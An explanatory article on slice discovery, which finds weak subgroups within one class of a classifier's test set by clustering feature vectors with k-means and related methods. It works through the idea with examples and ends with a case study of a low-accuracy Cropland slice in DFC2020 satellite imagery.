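# Finding the weak slices of a class by clustering a test set's feature vectors

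## Why can one accuracy figure for a class hide a failure?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It can do well on a category as a whole and still fail on one kind of example within it. Slice discovery is a way to evaluate classifiers by searching for groups of examples on which the model does badly, when nobody has labelled those groups beforehand. One common procedure takes all the test examples of a single category, sorts them into clusters of similar examples and measures the model's accuracy on each cluster.

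### Classes, test sets and the confusion matrix

A classifier for satellite images might take a picture of a patch of ground and return one of eight categories, called classes, such as "Forest", "Cropland", "Grassland" and "Water". *Better, Not Just More* (2023), a survey of ways to improve the data behind such models, uses this task for its experiments. For two of these experiments, the team randomly divided 6,114 labelled images into 4,000 for training, 1,128 for validation and 986 for testing. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels of the training images. The validation images are used to choose among versions of the model. The test images are used in neither step, so accuracy on them estimates accuracy on new images.

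Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and over a whole test set it can mislead badly. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of a subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time and has no predictive power at all. The usual remedy is to break the results down by class in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class (some authors swap the two). Google's example concerns three species of iris:

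| True species | Predicted Setosa | Predicted Versicolor | Predicted Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Versicolor | 6 | 141 | 7 |
| Virginica | 2 | 27 | 109 |

The Virginica row holds 138 flowers. The model classified 109 of them (79%) correctly and labelled most of the others Versicolor. Accuracy within one true class is called recall. *Metrics and scoring*, from the manual of the machine learning library scikit-learn, defines recall as tp / (tp + fn), where tp is the number of class members the model classified correctly and fn is the number it missed. Every flower in the row is a Virginica, so each prediction counts towards either tp or fn, and accuracy equals recall. The same is true for any part of the row.

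Recall doesn't count the flowers of other species that the model wrongly labelled Versicolor. The model recognised 141 of the 154 Versicolor flowers, a recall of 92%. But it labelled 180 flowers Versicolor, and 39 of those were other species, so its precision (the share of flowers with the label that are Versicolor) is only 78%. Dividing the true Versicolor flowers into groups can't reveal those 39 mistakes, because the mislabelled flowers belong to other classes. Finding false alarms requires examining those classes too.

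The restriction to one row is worth accepting because every group then contains a single true class, so the mix of classes can't affect its accuracy. Suppose a model recognises half of all diseased patients and 90% of all healthy ones. Its accuracy is 86% in a group where 10% of the patients are diseased, but 66% in a group where 60% are, although it handles diseased and healthy patients equally well in both groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) grouped diseased and healthy patients together and had to allow for this effect when comparing accuracies.

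### Class accuracy as a weighted average

A confusion matrix counts errors only by class. The 27 Virginica flowers that the model misclassified as Versicolor could be scattered randomly across the class or all come from one meadow, and the matrix would be the same.

From here on, a slice means a subset of the test examples in one true class. If a class has 200 test images, and the model classifies 150 of them with 96% accuracy and the other 50 with 20% accuracy, it gets 144 + 10 = 154 images right, and the class scores 77%.

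In general, let slices 1 to k divide the n examples of a class between them without overlap. If slice i has nᵢ examples and slice accuracy aᵢ, the model gets nᵢaᵢ of them right. Adding these up and dividing by n gives the class accuracy A:

A = (n₁/n)·a₁ + (n₂/n)·a₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·aₖ

Class accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, each weighted by the slice's share of the class. In the example, this gives 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 20% = 77%.

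The identity also limits how low a slice's accuracy can be. For a given class accuracy A, a slice with share w of the class does worst when the model gets every other example in the class right. The slice's accuracy is then (A − (1 − w)) / w, or zero if that is negative. If a class scores 77%, a slice containing a quarter of its examples must score at least 8%. If a class scores 95%, the model could be wrong on every example in a slice that makes up 5% of the class.

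The weights come from the test set, and the mix of images may be different where people use the model. If the two kinds of image in the example were equally common there, the same model would score 58% on the class. Developers who watch only the class figure also have little reason to work on the small slice. Raising the large slice from 96% to 100% adds three points to the class accuracy, and so does raising the small one from 20% to 32%.

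### When a slice counts as weak

Some difference between slices is normal, so a definition needs a margin. For a slice S of a class C and a margin ε (epsilon), S is a weak slice if

accuracy(S) < accuracy(C) − ε

Some authors call such a slice a "blindspot". With ε at 10 percentage points, the slice of 50 images qualifies because its accuracy is 57 points below that of its class.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper on a slice discovery method of that name, instead compare the slice with the examples outside it. They allow any performance measure that suits the task and leave the threshold ε to the application. In their experiments with trained models, they measure accuracy and set ε to 10. Within a class, if the slice has share w, its distance from the class average is (1 − w) times its distance from the rest of the class. The 50 images are 76 points below the other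 150, so they are 0.75 × 76 = 57 points below the class average. The choice of comparison matters more for large slices. A slice that makes up half of a class and lies 12 points below the other half is only 6 points below the average, so with a threshold of 10 points it counts as weak when compared with the other half but not when compared with the average. Both definitions concern accuracy over the whole population of possible examples, and a test set gives only an estimate of it.

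### Hidden stratification

Hidden stratification is the presence within a class of unlabelled subgroups on which the model performs differently. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trace it to labels too coarse to capture the variation in the data. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some at its edge. They add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones. The cases that matter most to patients may therefore count least in a weighted average. In *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) say that models trained only on coarse labels usually perform very differently across subclasses.

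Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured how large the effect can be on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs labeled with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones of equal size. They trained a network on the broad labels only, then used the narrow labels to split up its results. In the worst cases, a narrow group scored more than 30 points below its broad class. Because groups differ somewhat by chance, the team also shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and measured again. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so about a third of the original variance is what arbitrary groups of that size would produce, and the rest is associated with the content of the pictures.

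In a further test they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals, the broad class that contains them, fell only from 69% to 65%. The class figure is a weighted average, and dolphins make up a fifth of the class, so their 14-point drop lowers it by only 2.8 points. Smaller drops in the other four groups account for the rest.

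The dolphins are also an example of a gap in the definition of a weak slice. After losing 14 points, they are only one point below the class average, so no sensible margin would flag them. Because the definition compares a group with its class average, it can miss a group that does much worse than it could have done but about as well as the rest of the class.

### Three ways to look for subgroups

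Oakden-Rayner and colleagues distinguish three approaches: label the subgroups in advance, inspect the model's errors by eye, or search for subgroups with an algorithm.

Labelling in advance, called schema completion, needs an expert to list the subgroups that matter and people to label every test example by subgroup. A great advantage is that each group has a name and a definition from the start, and a professional body could even set those definitions for everyone. A radiologist labelled fractures this way for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures overall, but 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, an uncommon type, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This approach misses any subgroup the expert did not think of. Labelling everything is also slow and sometimes impossible, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

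An easier version uses metadata, meaning facts already recorded about each example, such as a patient's age and sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes this as current standard practice. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes explicit that it works only where the records exist. Often they don't. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity. Records can also describe the wrong attribute. When Bissoto and colleagues added two kinds of artificial mark to a set of X-rays and split the images by one kind, they missed the much larger performance gap that the other kind caused.

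Error auditing, or inspecting errors by eye, needs no list of subgroups. An auditor looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. A radiologist discovered this way that a chest X-ray model tended to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup may contribute too few mistakes to form one. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, invites readers to look for patterns in all 155 mistakes that a standard image model made when detecting cars in 50,000 photographs. Several of these turned out to be cars with the wrong label. Trends are hard to find by scrolling through the mistakes, but an algorithm later suggested several weak groups, including car interiors and vintage trucks. The same researchers warn in *Domino* that manual inspection is prone to confirmation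 bias.

An auditor also can't calculate a slice's error rate from the mistakes alone. In the 200-image example, 40 of the 46 mistakes come from the weak slice. An auditor who saw only the mistakes would notice that most were of one kind, but would need the correct predictions to learn that this kind makes up just a quarter of the class.

An algorithm can search for weak slices by measuring how similar images are, instead of relying on an expert's list or an auditor's visual inspection. A neural network turns an image into a label in stages, and at a late stage it represents the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. In the satellite study, each vector has 512 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates that place each image at a point in a latent space, where images that the network represents similarly lie close together. An algorithm can group neighbouring points,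 and the share of images in each group that the model labels correctly is the group's slice accuracy.

Clustering the feature vectors requires test examples with ordinary class labels and a network to compute the vectors, but no subgroup labels, so it is useful where metadata are missing. Early slice-finding methods often searched through metadata categories, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), and later ones used learned representations because the data might not include the right categories. An image collection is unlikely to have labels for which cars are vintage, for example, but vintage cars resemble one another, and a suitable network may place them together. The satellite study found two groups of "Cropland" images this way, one with 100% accuracy and one with 10%. On chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues found a wider spread of accuracy between discovered groups (about 0.61 to 0.92)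 than between groups from metadata (0.80 to 0.94), though part of this may reflect how common the disease was in each group.

An algorithm can still miss a subgroup whose members are scattered through the latent space, because they don't form one cluster. Even Domino, the best method tested in its own paper, missed more than 60% of the known weak slices. The groups an algorithm does find have no names. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes its own method for medical images, objects that these groups may be "clinically opaque", meaning that a doctor cannot tell what kind of patient they contain. Somebody still has to look at the images, as in an error audit, but they can start with a candidate group and its error rate.

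## How does clustering split a class into slices?

Splitting a class into slices by clustering takes six steps:

1. Take every test example whose true label is the chosen class, including those the model classified correctly.
2. Run each example through the network and record its feature vector. This network may be the classifier itself or a different one.
3. Put the features on comparable scales and, if the vectors are long, compress them to fewer numbers.
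4. Run a clustering algorithm, which gives each example a cluster number.
5. Treat each cluster as a slice. Count its examples, calculate its accuracy and find the wrong label that the model gives most often.
6. Look at examples from each slice, including a random selection.

The method doesn't use the classifier's predictions until step 5, so the clusters group images with similar feature vectors, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. When *Better, Not Just More* clustered the "Water" images in its satellite test set, they separated into rivers, lakes and open ocean. The model still classified "Water" accurately, so a cluster can have a clear meaning without being a weak slice.

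### The k-means algorithm

The satellite study used k-means, which Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, describes as the most used and most taught clustering method. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make this sum small:

SSE = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of image i, cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖² is the squared distance between them, which is the sum of their squared differences across all features. The total includes only each image's squared distance to its nearest centre. It is called the within-cluster sum of squares, or sum of squared errors (SSE). The "errors" are distances, not wrong labels.

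From a set of starting centres, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

- **Assign:** put each image in the cluster with the nearest centre.
- **Update:** move each centre to the average of the images in its cluster.

Neither step can raise the SSE. The first assigns each image to its nearest center, and the second moves each center to its group's average, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the group's images. Because there are only finitely many ways to divide the images, the groups eventually stop changing.

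Suppose eight images from one class have the feature vectors (8,2), (9,2), (8,3), (9,3), (2,7), (3,7), (2,8) and (3,8). On a graph they form two squares, one at the lower right and one at the upper left. Let k be 2, and let both centres start in the lower-right square, at (8,2) and (9,2).

| Round | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Images nearest centre 1 | Images nearest centre 2 | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
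| 1 | (8, 2) | (9, 2) | (8,2), (8,3) and the upper-left square | (9,2), (9,3) | 246 |
| 2 | (4.33, 5.83) | (9, 2.5) | The upper-left square | The lower-right square | 29.6 |
| 3 | (2.5, 7.5) | (8.5, 2.5) | The upper-left square | The lower-right square | 4 |

In round 1, all four upper-left images join cluster 1 because centre 1 is slightly closer to them than centre 2 is. Including them in the cluster's average moves centre 1 far to the left. In round 2, (8,2) and (8,3) are much closer to centre 2, so they change clusters. No image changes clusters in round 3, so the algorithm stops with centres at (2.5,7.5) and (8.5,2.5).

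Suppose the model labels all four lower-right images correctly but only one of the upper-left four. The slice accuracies are then 100% and 25%, and the class accuracy is 62.5%. The second slice is 37.5 points below the class, far more than the 10 points needed to call it weak. But three mistakes placed at random among these eight images would all fall in the same slice one time in seven, so chance alone could produce this gap.

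In this example k-means recovered from a poor start, but it can also get stuck. Suppose four images are at (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1), and the centres start on the first two. K-means groups the two lower images together and the two upper images together. The centres move to (2,0) and (2,1), then stop. The SSE is 16, whereas separating the left pair from the right pair would give an SSE of 1. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest SSE. scikit-learn's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* uses ten starts for clusters of uneven size.

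### Choosing k

Minimising the SSE is not enough to choose k, because more centres always allow a lower total. For the eight images, the lowest possible SSE is 126 with one cluster, 4 with two, 3 with three and 2 with four. It reaches zero when every image is its own cluster.

The elbow method is to plot the SSE against k and find the bend after which the curve flattens. Here the bend is clearly at 2. But Schubert shows that the plot has much the same shape for uniformly scattered points, which have no clusters. Where the bend appears also depends on the scale of the axes and the largest k plotted.

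A second rule uses the silhouette, which compares an image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next one. If a is its average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Silhouette values run from −1 to 1, and the rule picks the k with the highest average. With two clusters, the image at (8,2) has a = 1.14 and b = 7.79, so s = 0.85. If a third cluster splits the lower-right square into a top pair and a bottom pair, a falls to 1, but b falls to 1.21, so s drops to 0.17. Computing b requires a second cluster, so the rule can never choose k = 1, which would leave the class whole.

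The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats the clusters as a statistical model and penalises complexity:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of images. A lower score is better. For 200 images with two features, each extra round cluster adds three quantities (two coordinates for its centre and one for its share of the images). This raises the penalty by 3 × ln 200, or about 16, so an extra cluster lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than that.

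Schubert tried many such rules on artificial data. The table gives the number of clusters that three of them chose. Where it shows two numbers, the rule's choice depended on the largest k allowed.

| Rule | Three separate clusters | 25 clusters, some touching | Uniform scatter | One round cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow (an automatic detector, Kneedle) | 3 | 8 or 10 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 6 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
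| BIC (corrected formula) | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The elbow, the silhouette and BIC all work when the clusters are obvious. Only BIC identified the two datasets without clusters, and an earlier published version of its formula chose 9 or 25 clusters for the uniform scatter. These are toy datasets whose clusters suit k-means, so the results are better evidence of the failures of the elbow and the silhouette than of how well BIC would do on image features.

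The silhouette can also miss real groups. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) simulated pairs of equal-sized subgroups and applied a common rule that a silhouette of at least 0.5 indicates clusters. In one set of simulations, k-means reached that threshold only when the subgroups differed by 2.1 standard deviations on at least two thirds of the features. A low silhouette is therefore weak evidence that a class has no subgroups.

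Another way to choose k is to check whether the same clusters come back on different subsamples of the data. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual protocol. For each k, the analyst draws several random subsamples, clusters each one, and measures how much the results disagree, then picks the k with the least disagreement. One measure is the share of points that change cluster after the cluster numbers are matched as closely as possible. Rerunning k-means on the same images from new starting centres is a weaker check. It shows whether the algorithm gets stuck in a local optimum, while subsampling also shows whether the clusters depend on which images happened to be in the test set.

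If a class has four clusters at the corners of a square, k = 2 splits some samples into top and bottom and others into left and right. With k = 5, one of the four clusters is split in two, and which one varies from sample to sample. Only k = 4 gives the same clusters each time. But if a class has three clusters and two of them are close together, k = 2 reliably merges those two, so the result is stable but wrong. Disagreement between samples also grows with k even in data without clusters, and analysts often correct for this by comparing against structureless data. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing study that compared the different versions of the method.

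If k, the number of clusters, is too small, a weak group can be merged into a larger cluster that hides its low score. In the earlier example of 200 images, a cluster that combined the 50 weak images with 100 of the others would score 71%. That is only 6 points below the class average, too small a gap to be flagged with a 10-point margin.

When k is too large, the clusters become fragments. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) warn that some of these fragments are spurious and make the worst slice look worse than any real subgroup. They tested different values of k on handwritten digits, with one class for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. After clustering each class, they retrained the model to do well on its worst cluster and measured its accuracy on the worst digit. This was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8%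 with 100. Accuracy was highest with 5 clusters, which is also the number of digits in each class.

A large k also takes more work, since somebody has to look at every cluster. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Prasse, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of climate-change images that used 5,000 clusters. The team behind that study labelled 50,000 images by hand and ended up with 21 themes. With an ideal clustering, 2,100 images might have been enough.

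Many teams try a range of values for k. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means within each class for every k from 2 to 5. For each k, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images each with the largest difference in error rate, and from these pairs they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. Unlike the rules above, this one looks for differences in performance, which is what the clustering is for, but picking the largest difference also favours differences that arose by chance. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) clustered students by their activity logs in two stages. The researchers first chose five clusters using the silhouette and a similar score. One contained 65% of the students, so they clustered that group again and found four clusters within it. They report that maximising the silhouette alone can favour coarse groups.

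### What k-means assumes

k-means returns k clusters from any data with at least k distinct points. Imagine images spread evenly along a line, with no gap anywhere. Cutting the line at its midpoint removes 75% of the SSE, which looks like a great success. If accuracy falls steadily from one end to the other, the two halves will also have different accuracies. The difference is real and may be useful, but there is no natural boundary between the halves and no reason to think of them as two kinds of image.

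The algorithm also works best for round clusters of similar spread. *The next‐generation K‐means algorithm* derives this from a statistical model in which every cluster is a spherical Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in all directions, and all clusters share one variance σ². For n images with m features, twice the negative log-likelihood is

mn ln σ² + SSE/σ²

up to a constant. Whatever the value of σ², the centres and memberships that make the data most likely are the ones that minimise the SSE. k-means therefore finds the best-fitting clusters under this model, and may do badly when the model is wrong.

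*What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails* (Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2016) shows k-means failing on data that look easy to cluster by eye. The algorithm failed on three well-separated clusters with different radii, and on stretched clusters when one pointed in a different direction from the others. In another test, four outliers spoiled the result because k-means used one of its three centres for some of them.

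The test most relevant to weak slices used three round, well-separated clusters of equal radius that held 69%, 29% and 2% of the data. k-means didn't find them, because splitting a large cluster can lower the SSE more than separating a small one. Suppose 1,000 images form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and another 10 images sit 6 units from its centre. Giving the 10 their own centre lowers the SSE by about 360, while cutting the large cloud in half lowers it by about 640. With k = 2, splitting the ordinary images therefore gives the better score, and the unusual ones don't get their own cluster.

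Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods, including k-means, often missed small clusters even when these were well separated. These clusters were frequently the rare subgroups on which the model did badly. Raising k helps because each further split of the large cluster improves the fit less than the one before, until separating the small group improves it more. The researchers therefore split every cluster into five pieces, and kept a piece as a new cluster only if it had enough members and its images had a higher silhouette score than in the original clustering.

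Finally, the features that vary most have the most influence on k-means clusters. Suppose the eight images have a third feature, equal to 0 for two opposite corners of each square and 20 for the other two. Splitting the images by square now gives an SSE of 804, while splitting them by the new feature gives only 126. The squares no longer determine the clusters, even though they are as far apart as before. If each feature is first divided by its standard deviation, splitting by square gives the lower SSE, 8.5 compared with 16 for the new feature. But features that are mostly noise then count as much as informative ones.

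K-means can miss a weak subgroup even if the model's latent space partly separates it from the rest of the class. Sohoni and colleagues argue that a gap in accuracy between two subgroups implies at least partial separation. A model's prediction depends only on the feature vector, so the model would do equally well on both subgroups if their feature vectors had identical distributions. But the feature vectors may vary much less along the direction that separates the subgroups than with, say, the brightness of the image, and k-means would then divide the class by brightness.

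Distances also become inflated when vectors have many features, so the scikit-learn guide to clustering suggests running principal component analysis (PCA) first. PCA replaces the features with fewer combinations of them that preserve as much of the variance as possible, but it can discard a low-variance direction that matters for accuracy. Another option is UMAP, which arranges the points in fewer dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) found that most clustering algorithms worked best on image features after UMAP, and that it made little difference whether 5 dimensions or 200 were kept. The silhouette was also a good guide to cluster quality when measured after UMAP.

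### Other clustering algorithms

A Gaussian mixture relaxes the assumption of round, equal clusters. It describes the class as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Cloud j has a share πⱼ of the images, a centre μⱼ and its own shape Σⱼ, which may be wide, narrow or tilted. Each image has a probability of belonging to each cloud, and the analyst can assign it to the most probable one. The analyst still has to choose k. With 512-number vectors, describing the shape of one cloud also takes 131,328 numbers, far more than a class of a few hundred images can determine. Sohoni and colleagues used mixtures on compressed features but returned to k-means for raw vectors of 2,048 numbers. Some slice discovery methods add the classifier's predictions to the mixture, so that its errors also influence the clusters.

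Agglomerative clustering, the common form of hierarchical clustering, starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two. One version, Ward's method, makes the merge that raises the SSE least. For the eight images, the last merge joins the two squares and raises the SSE from 4 to 126, so the obvious place to stop is just before it. *Class Introspection* (2021), which searches for unlabelled subclasses by clustering explanations of a classifier's decisions, prefers hierarchical clustering because the number of subclasses isn't known in advance. An analyst still has to decide when to stop merging, which fixes the number of clusters just as k does, but can look at coarser or finer slices without rerunning the clustering. The standard algorithm is slow on large datasets, but a single class of a test set is usually small.

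Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and its successor HDBSCAN group points that are crowded together. The clusters can have any shape, and the number of clusters, k, doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Points outside the crowded regions are labelled "noise" and belong to no cluster. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, HDBSCAN labelled every student as noise. Anyone using such a method to find weak slices should also measure accuracy on the noise, since unusual images may be the ones the model gets wrong.

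Lowe and colleagues compared these approaches, apart from Gaussian mixtures, on image features from 26 datasets. Agglomerative clustering did best when given the correct number of clusters, but only by a small margin over k-means and two other methods. HDBSCAN came last, largely because it often put half the images in the noise group, which the scoring penalized. The ranking may not hold for slices, because the experiment tested how well clusters matched the labels of whole datasets, and subgroups within one class are usually more alike than different classes are. Still, the small differences suggest that replacing k-means with another general-purpose algorithm will seldom change the results much.

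### Do real classes contain several clusters?

Clustering is most useful when the images of a class form separate groups rather than one even cloud. In *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis*, Bolatov, Legg and colleagues (2025) used a standard image network to extract features from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes, and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP. Annual crops, pasture, rivers, and seas and lakes each split into clearly separate clusters. The same kind of plot for handwritten 3s had one large cluster of typical digits and several smaller ones of less usual shapes.

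These UMAP plots need some caution, because they don't preserve distances and can exaggerate gaps. The team also compared classifiers that describe each class by one Gaussian with ones that use two or five. The extra Gaussians clearly helped to tell pasture from rivers, which both had several clusters in the plots. They made little difference for industrial and residential areas, which had one cluster each. This is consistent with separate clusters, though several Gaussians can also describe a single curved cloud of points better than one can.

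Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, found further evidence in networks trained only on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. They measured how well the networks separated the narrower groups inside each class, which training did not directly encourage. Networks that separated these groups better also tended to classify new images better, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The separation generally increased in deeper layers.

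Sohoni and colleagues found clusters that corresponded to actual failures. In the class of digits from 5 to 9, they had made the 8s rare in training, and their method consistently found a cluster consisting largely of 8s. It often also found a cluster they hadn't planned, of 7s with a bar through the stem, on which the model's accuracy was below 90%. The method did much worse on photographs of celebrities, where the clusters in each class hardly matched the known subgroups until the team took the features from a different network.

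## What did clustering show about cropland in satellite images?

The last of three experiments in *Better, Not Just More* used a neural network to sort satellite images into eight kinds of land cover. The network often mistook "Cropland" for "Grassland". Clustering the "Cropland" test images showed that these mistakes were concentrated in certain slices. The network classified every image in one slice correctly, but only 10% of the images in another.

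### How the images got their labels

The images come from DFC2020, a dataset made for a 2020 land-cover mapping contest. According to *Global Land-Cover Mapping With Weak Supervision* (Robinson, Malkin and colleagues, 2021), the organisers took one scene from each of seven regions: Khabarovsk in Russia, Mumbai, Kippa-Ring in Australia, Mexico City, Bandar Anzali in Iran, the Black Forest in Germany, and Cape Town. They cut the scenes into 6,114 patches that don't overlap. Each patch is a square 256 pixels wide, and each pixel covers 10 metres, so a patch is 2.56 km across. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, recorded the images in 13 bands of visible and infrared light, and the cropland study used ten of those bands.

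To label a scene, the organisers first marked several dozen examples of each class using aerial photographs in Google Earth. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label the remaining pixels. Then they inspected the resulting map, added examples and retrained, usually several dozen times. They compared more than 500 random points with aerial photographs, and the inspector agreed with the map at 82.4% of them. "Cropland" was one of the less reliable classes, partly because it was confused with "Grassland".

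DFC2020 labels every pixel, but the experiment needed one label per patch, so the team used the class that covered the most pixels. This method is less reliable for farmland than for open sea. According to *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation of Satellite Images for Land Cover Mapping* (2020), a DFC2020 patch contains either a single class or more than five. In a patch with six classes, the most common class may cover barely more than a sixth of the area. A "Cropland" patch may therefore be mostly other types of land, and may contain almost as much grassland as cropland.

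### The classifier and the clusters

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The team trained it for up to 1,000 passes through the training data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which came after 123 passes. It classified 656 of the 986 test patches correctly (66.53%).

The feature vectors came from a different ResNet-18, which a member of the team and a colleague had already trained on Sentinel-2 images without land-cover labels. They used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The team ran the test patches through this network and clustered the resulting vectors within each class using k-means. The clustering didn't use the classifier's predictions, so it didn't force the classifier's mistakes into the same cluster.

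The model classified "Water" accurately as a whole, but the paper gives no accuracy for the separate river, lake and ocean slices, and a small slice could still be weak. Robinson and colleagues give an example from the contest, where one winning team found that models using texture labelled 97.85% of all water pixels correctly but sometimes mistook water with waves for another class. The team trained extra models on colour alone to find the water, which raised the share labelled correctly to 98.96%.

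For "Cropland", the paper shows two slices "with different climate conditions or seasons". It attributes the weak slice's 10% accuracy to a likely resemblance to "Grassland" images in the training set. This inference is reasonable because "Grassland" was the usual wrong label for the "Cropland" class as a whole. Counting the wrong labels within the weak slice would test it directly, but the paper doesn't report that count.

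### How large were the two slices?

The paper doesn't state k or the number of images in each slice. It calls the slices it shows "dominant", so there may have been smaller ones too. If the two slices do cover the whole class, its recall r determines their sizes. Let s be the share of images in the accurate slice. Then

r = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.1, so s = (r − 0.1) / 0.9

If the recall r were 40%, a third of the cropland images would be in the accurate slice. At 55% it would be half, and at 70% two thirds. *Better, Not Just More* doesn't state r in its text, but r can be calculated from the paper's confusion matrix for the test set. The magazine that published the paper in 2024 printed corrections in 2025, which are worth checking before reusing the figures.

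If the 10% is rounded to the nearest whole number, the weak slice has at least ten images. Even with just ten in each slice, only about one in 8,400 random divisions of the same 20 results would produce a gap this large. But the images aren't independent. Neighbouring patches may show similar fields on the same day, so ten of them can provide much less evidence than ten independent images.

If the model were guessing between "Cropland" and "Grassland", it would label about half of the weak slice correctly. Its accuracy there is 10%, so it almost always chooses another label. This can happen without any fault in the training procedure. Suppose there are 100 training images that the network cannot tell apart, 90 of grassland and 10 of cropland. Labelling them all "Grassland" is right 90% of the time, and no other rule does better without more information, but accuracy on the cropland images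 is then zero. To test this explanation, one could look at the "Grassland" images near the weak slice in the latent space. If they greatly outnumber the cropland images and the model labels them correctly, it is choosing the more likely label for images it cannot tell apart.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. The organisers trained a separate random forest for each scene, so a systematic error in one scene could mislabel many patches that look alike. Those patches would probably share a cluster, and the model would be marked wrong for correctly predicting "Grassland". Scattered pixel errors matter less, because each patch label depends on 65,536 pixels and the errors mostly cancel out. In another experiment in the same paper, the team removed 123 training images with suspicious labels and retrained the classifier, which then got 690 test patches right instead of 656. Label errors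 in the training set therefore probably matter here, although the experiment didn't examine the cropland slices or correct any test labels.

### Did the training images come from the same places?

The paper describes the split into training, validation and test images as random. With a random split, about two thirds of the patches surrounding a test patch would be in the training set, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The paper's review of evaluation methods warns of this and cites a land-cover contest whose winner predicted the classes from geographical coordinates alone, without the spectral measurements.

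If the split was random, there would be about four training images for each test image, so the model would have trained on plenty of correctly labeled cropland like that in the weak slice, from the same scenes. Ambiguous images or wrong labels would then explain the failure better than a lack of examples.

But the sizes of the sets suggest that the test images may not be a random sample. The contest had its own validation and test sets. *Lens* (2026), which presents a tool for searching satellite images, reports that the official test set has 5,128 patches, which leaves 986 of the 6,114 for the official validation set. The team's test set also has 986 images, and its 4,000 training and 1,128 validation images add up to 5,128. Unless this is a coincidence, the team tested its model on the contest's validation set and randomly divided only the other images.

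The official validation and test sets differ. Robinson and colleagues report that one winning team found quite different distributions of grassland and wetlands in the two sets, and left those classes out when it trained on the validation labels. Another winning team fitted a network to the validation images, and it scored 70.4% on them but 48.4% on the test images. Refitting the network to the test images raised its test score only to 53.6%, so much of the gap must come from the test set being harder.

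If the cropland study used the official training and test sets, the weak slice may contain a kind of farmland that was rare or absent in training. "Grassland" may also have looked different in the two sets, which would affect where the model drew the boundary between the two classes. In that case, more varied training images could help a good deal, though they would do little for images that are inherently ambiguous.

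Comparing the validation and test accuracies would help show whether the split was random or the official one. With a random split, the two would usually differ by no more than about four percentage points because of sampling error. A much larger gap would suggest the official split.

### Was it season or place?

"Climate conditions or seasons" covers two explanations that may call for different fixes. An image from another month may solve a problem caused by the season, but if the cause is the region, the model may need training images from there. DFC2020 can't fully separate the two explanations. It has one scene per region, and Robinson and colleagues list a season for each scene, so comparing seasons also means comparing regions.

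The team could still rule out some possibilities by counting how many images in each cropland slice came from each region. If the weak slice came entirely from Khabarovsk, for example, "Khabarovsk cropland" would describe it better than a guess about climate. The team had the necessary information, since another of its experiments splits the same images by region. *Lens* notes that a copy of the dataset distributed by Copernicus-Bench has the locations removed, so users of that copy would have to get them elsewhere.

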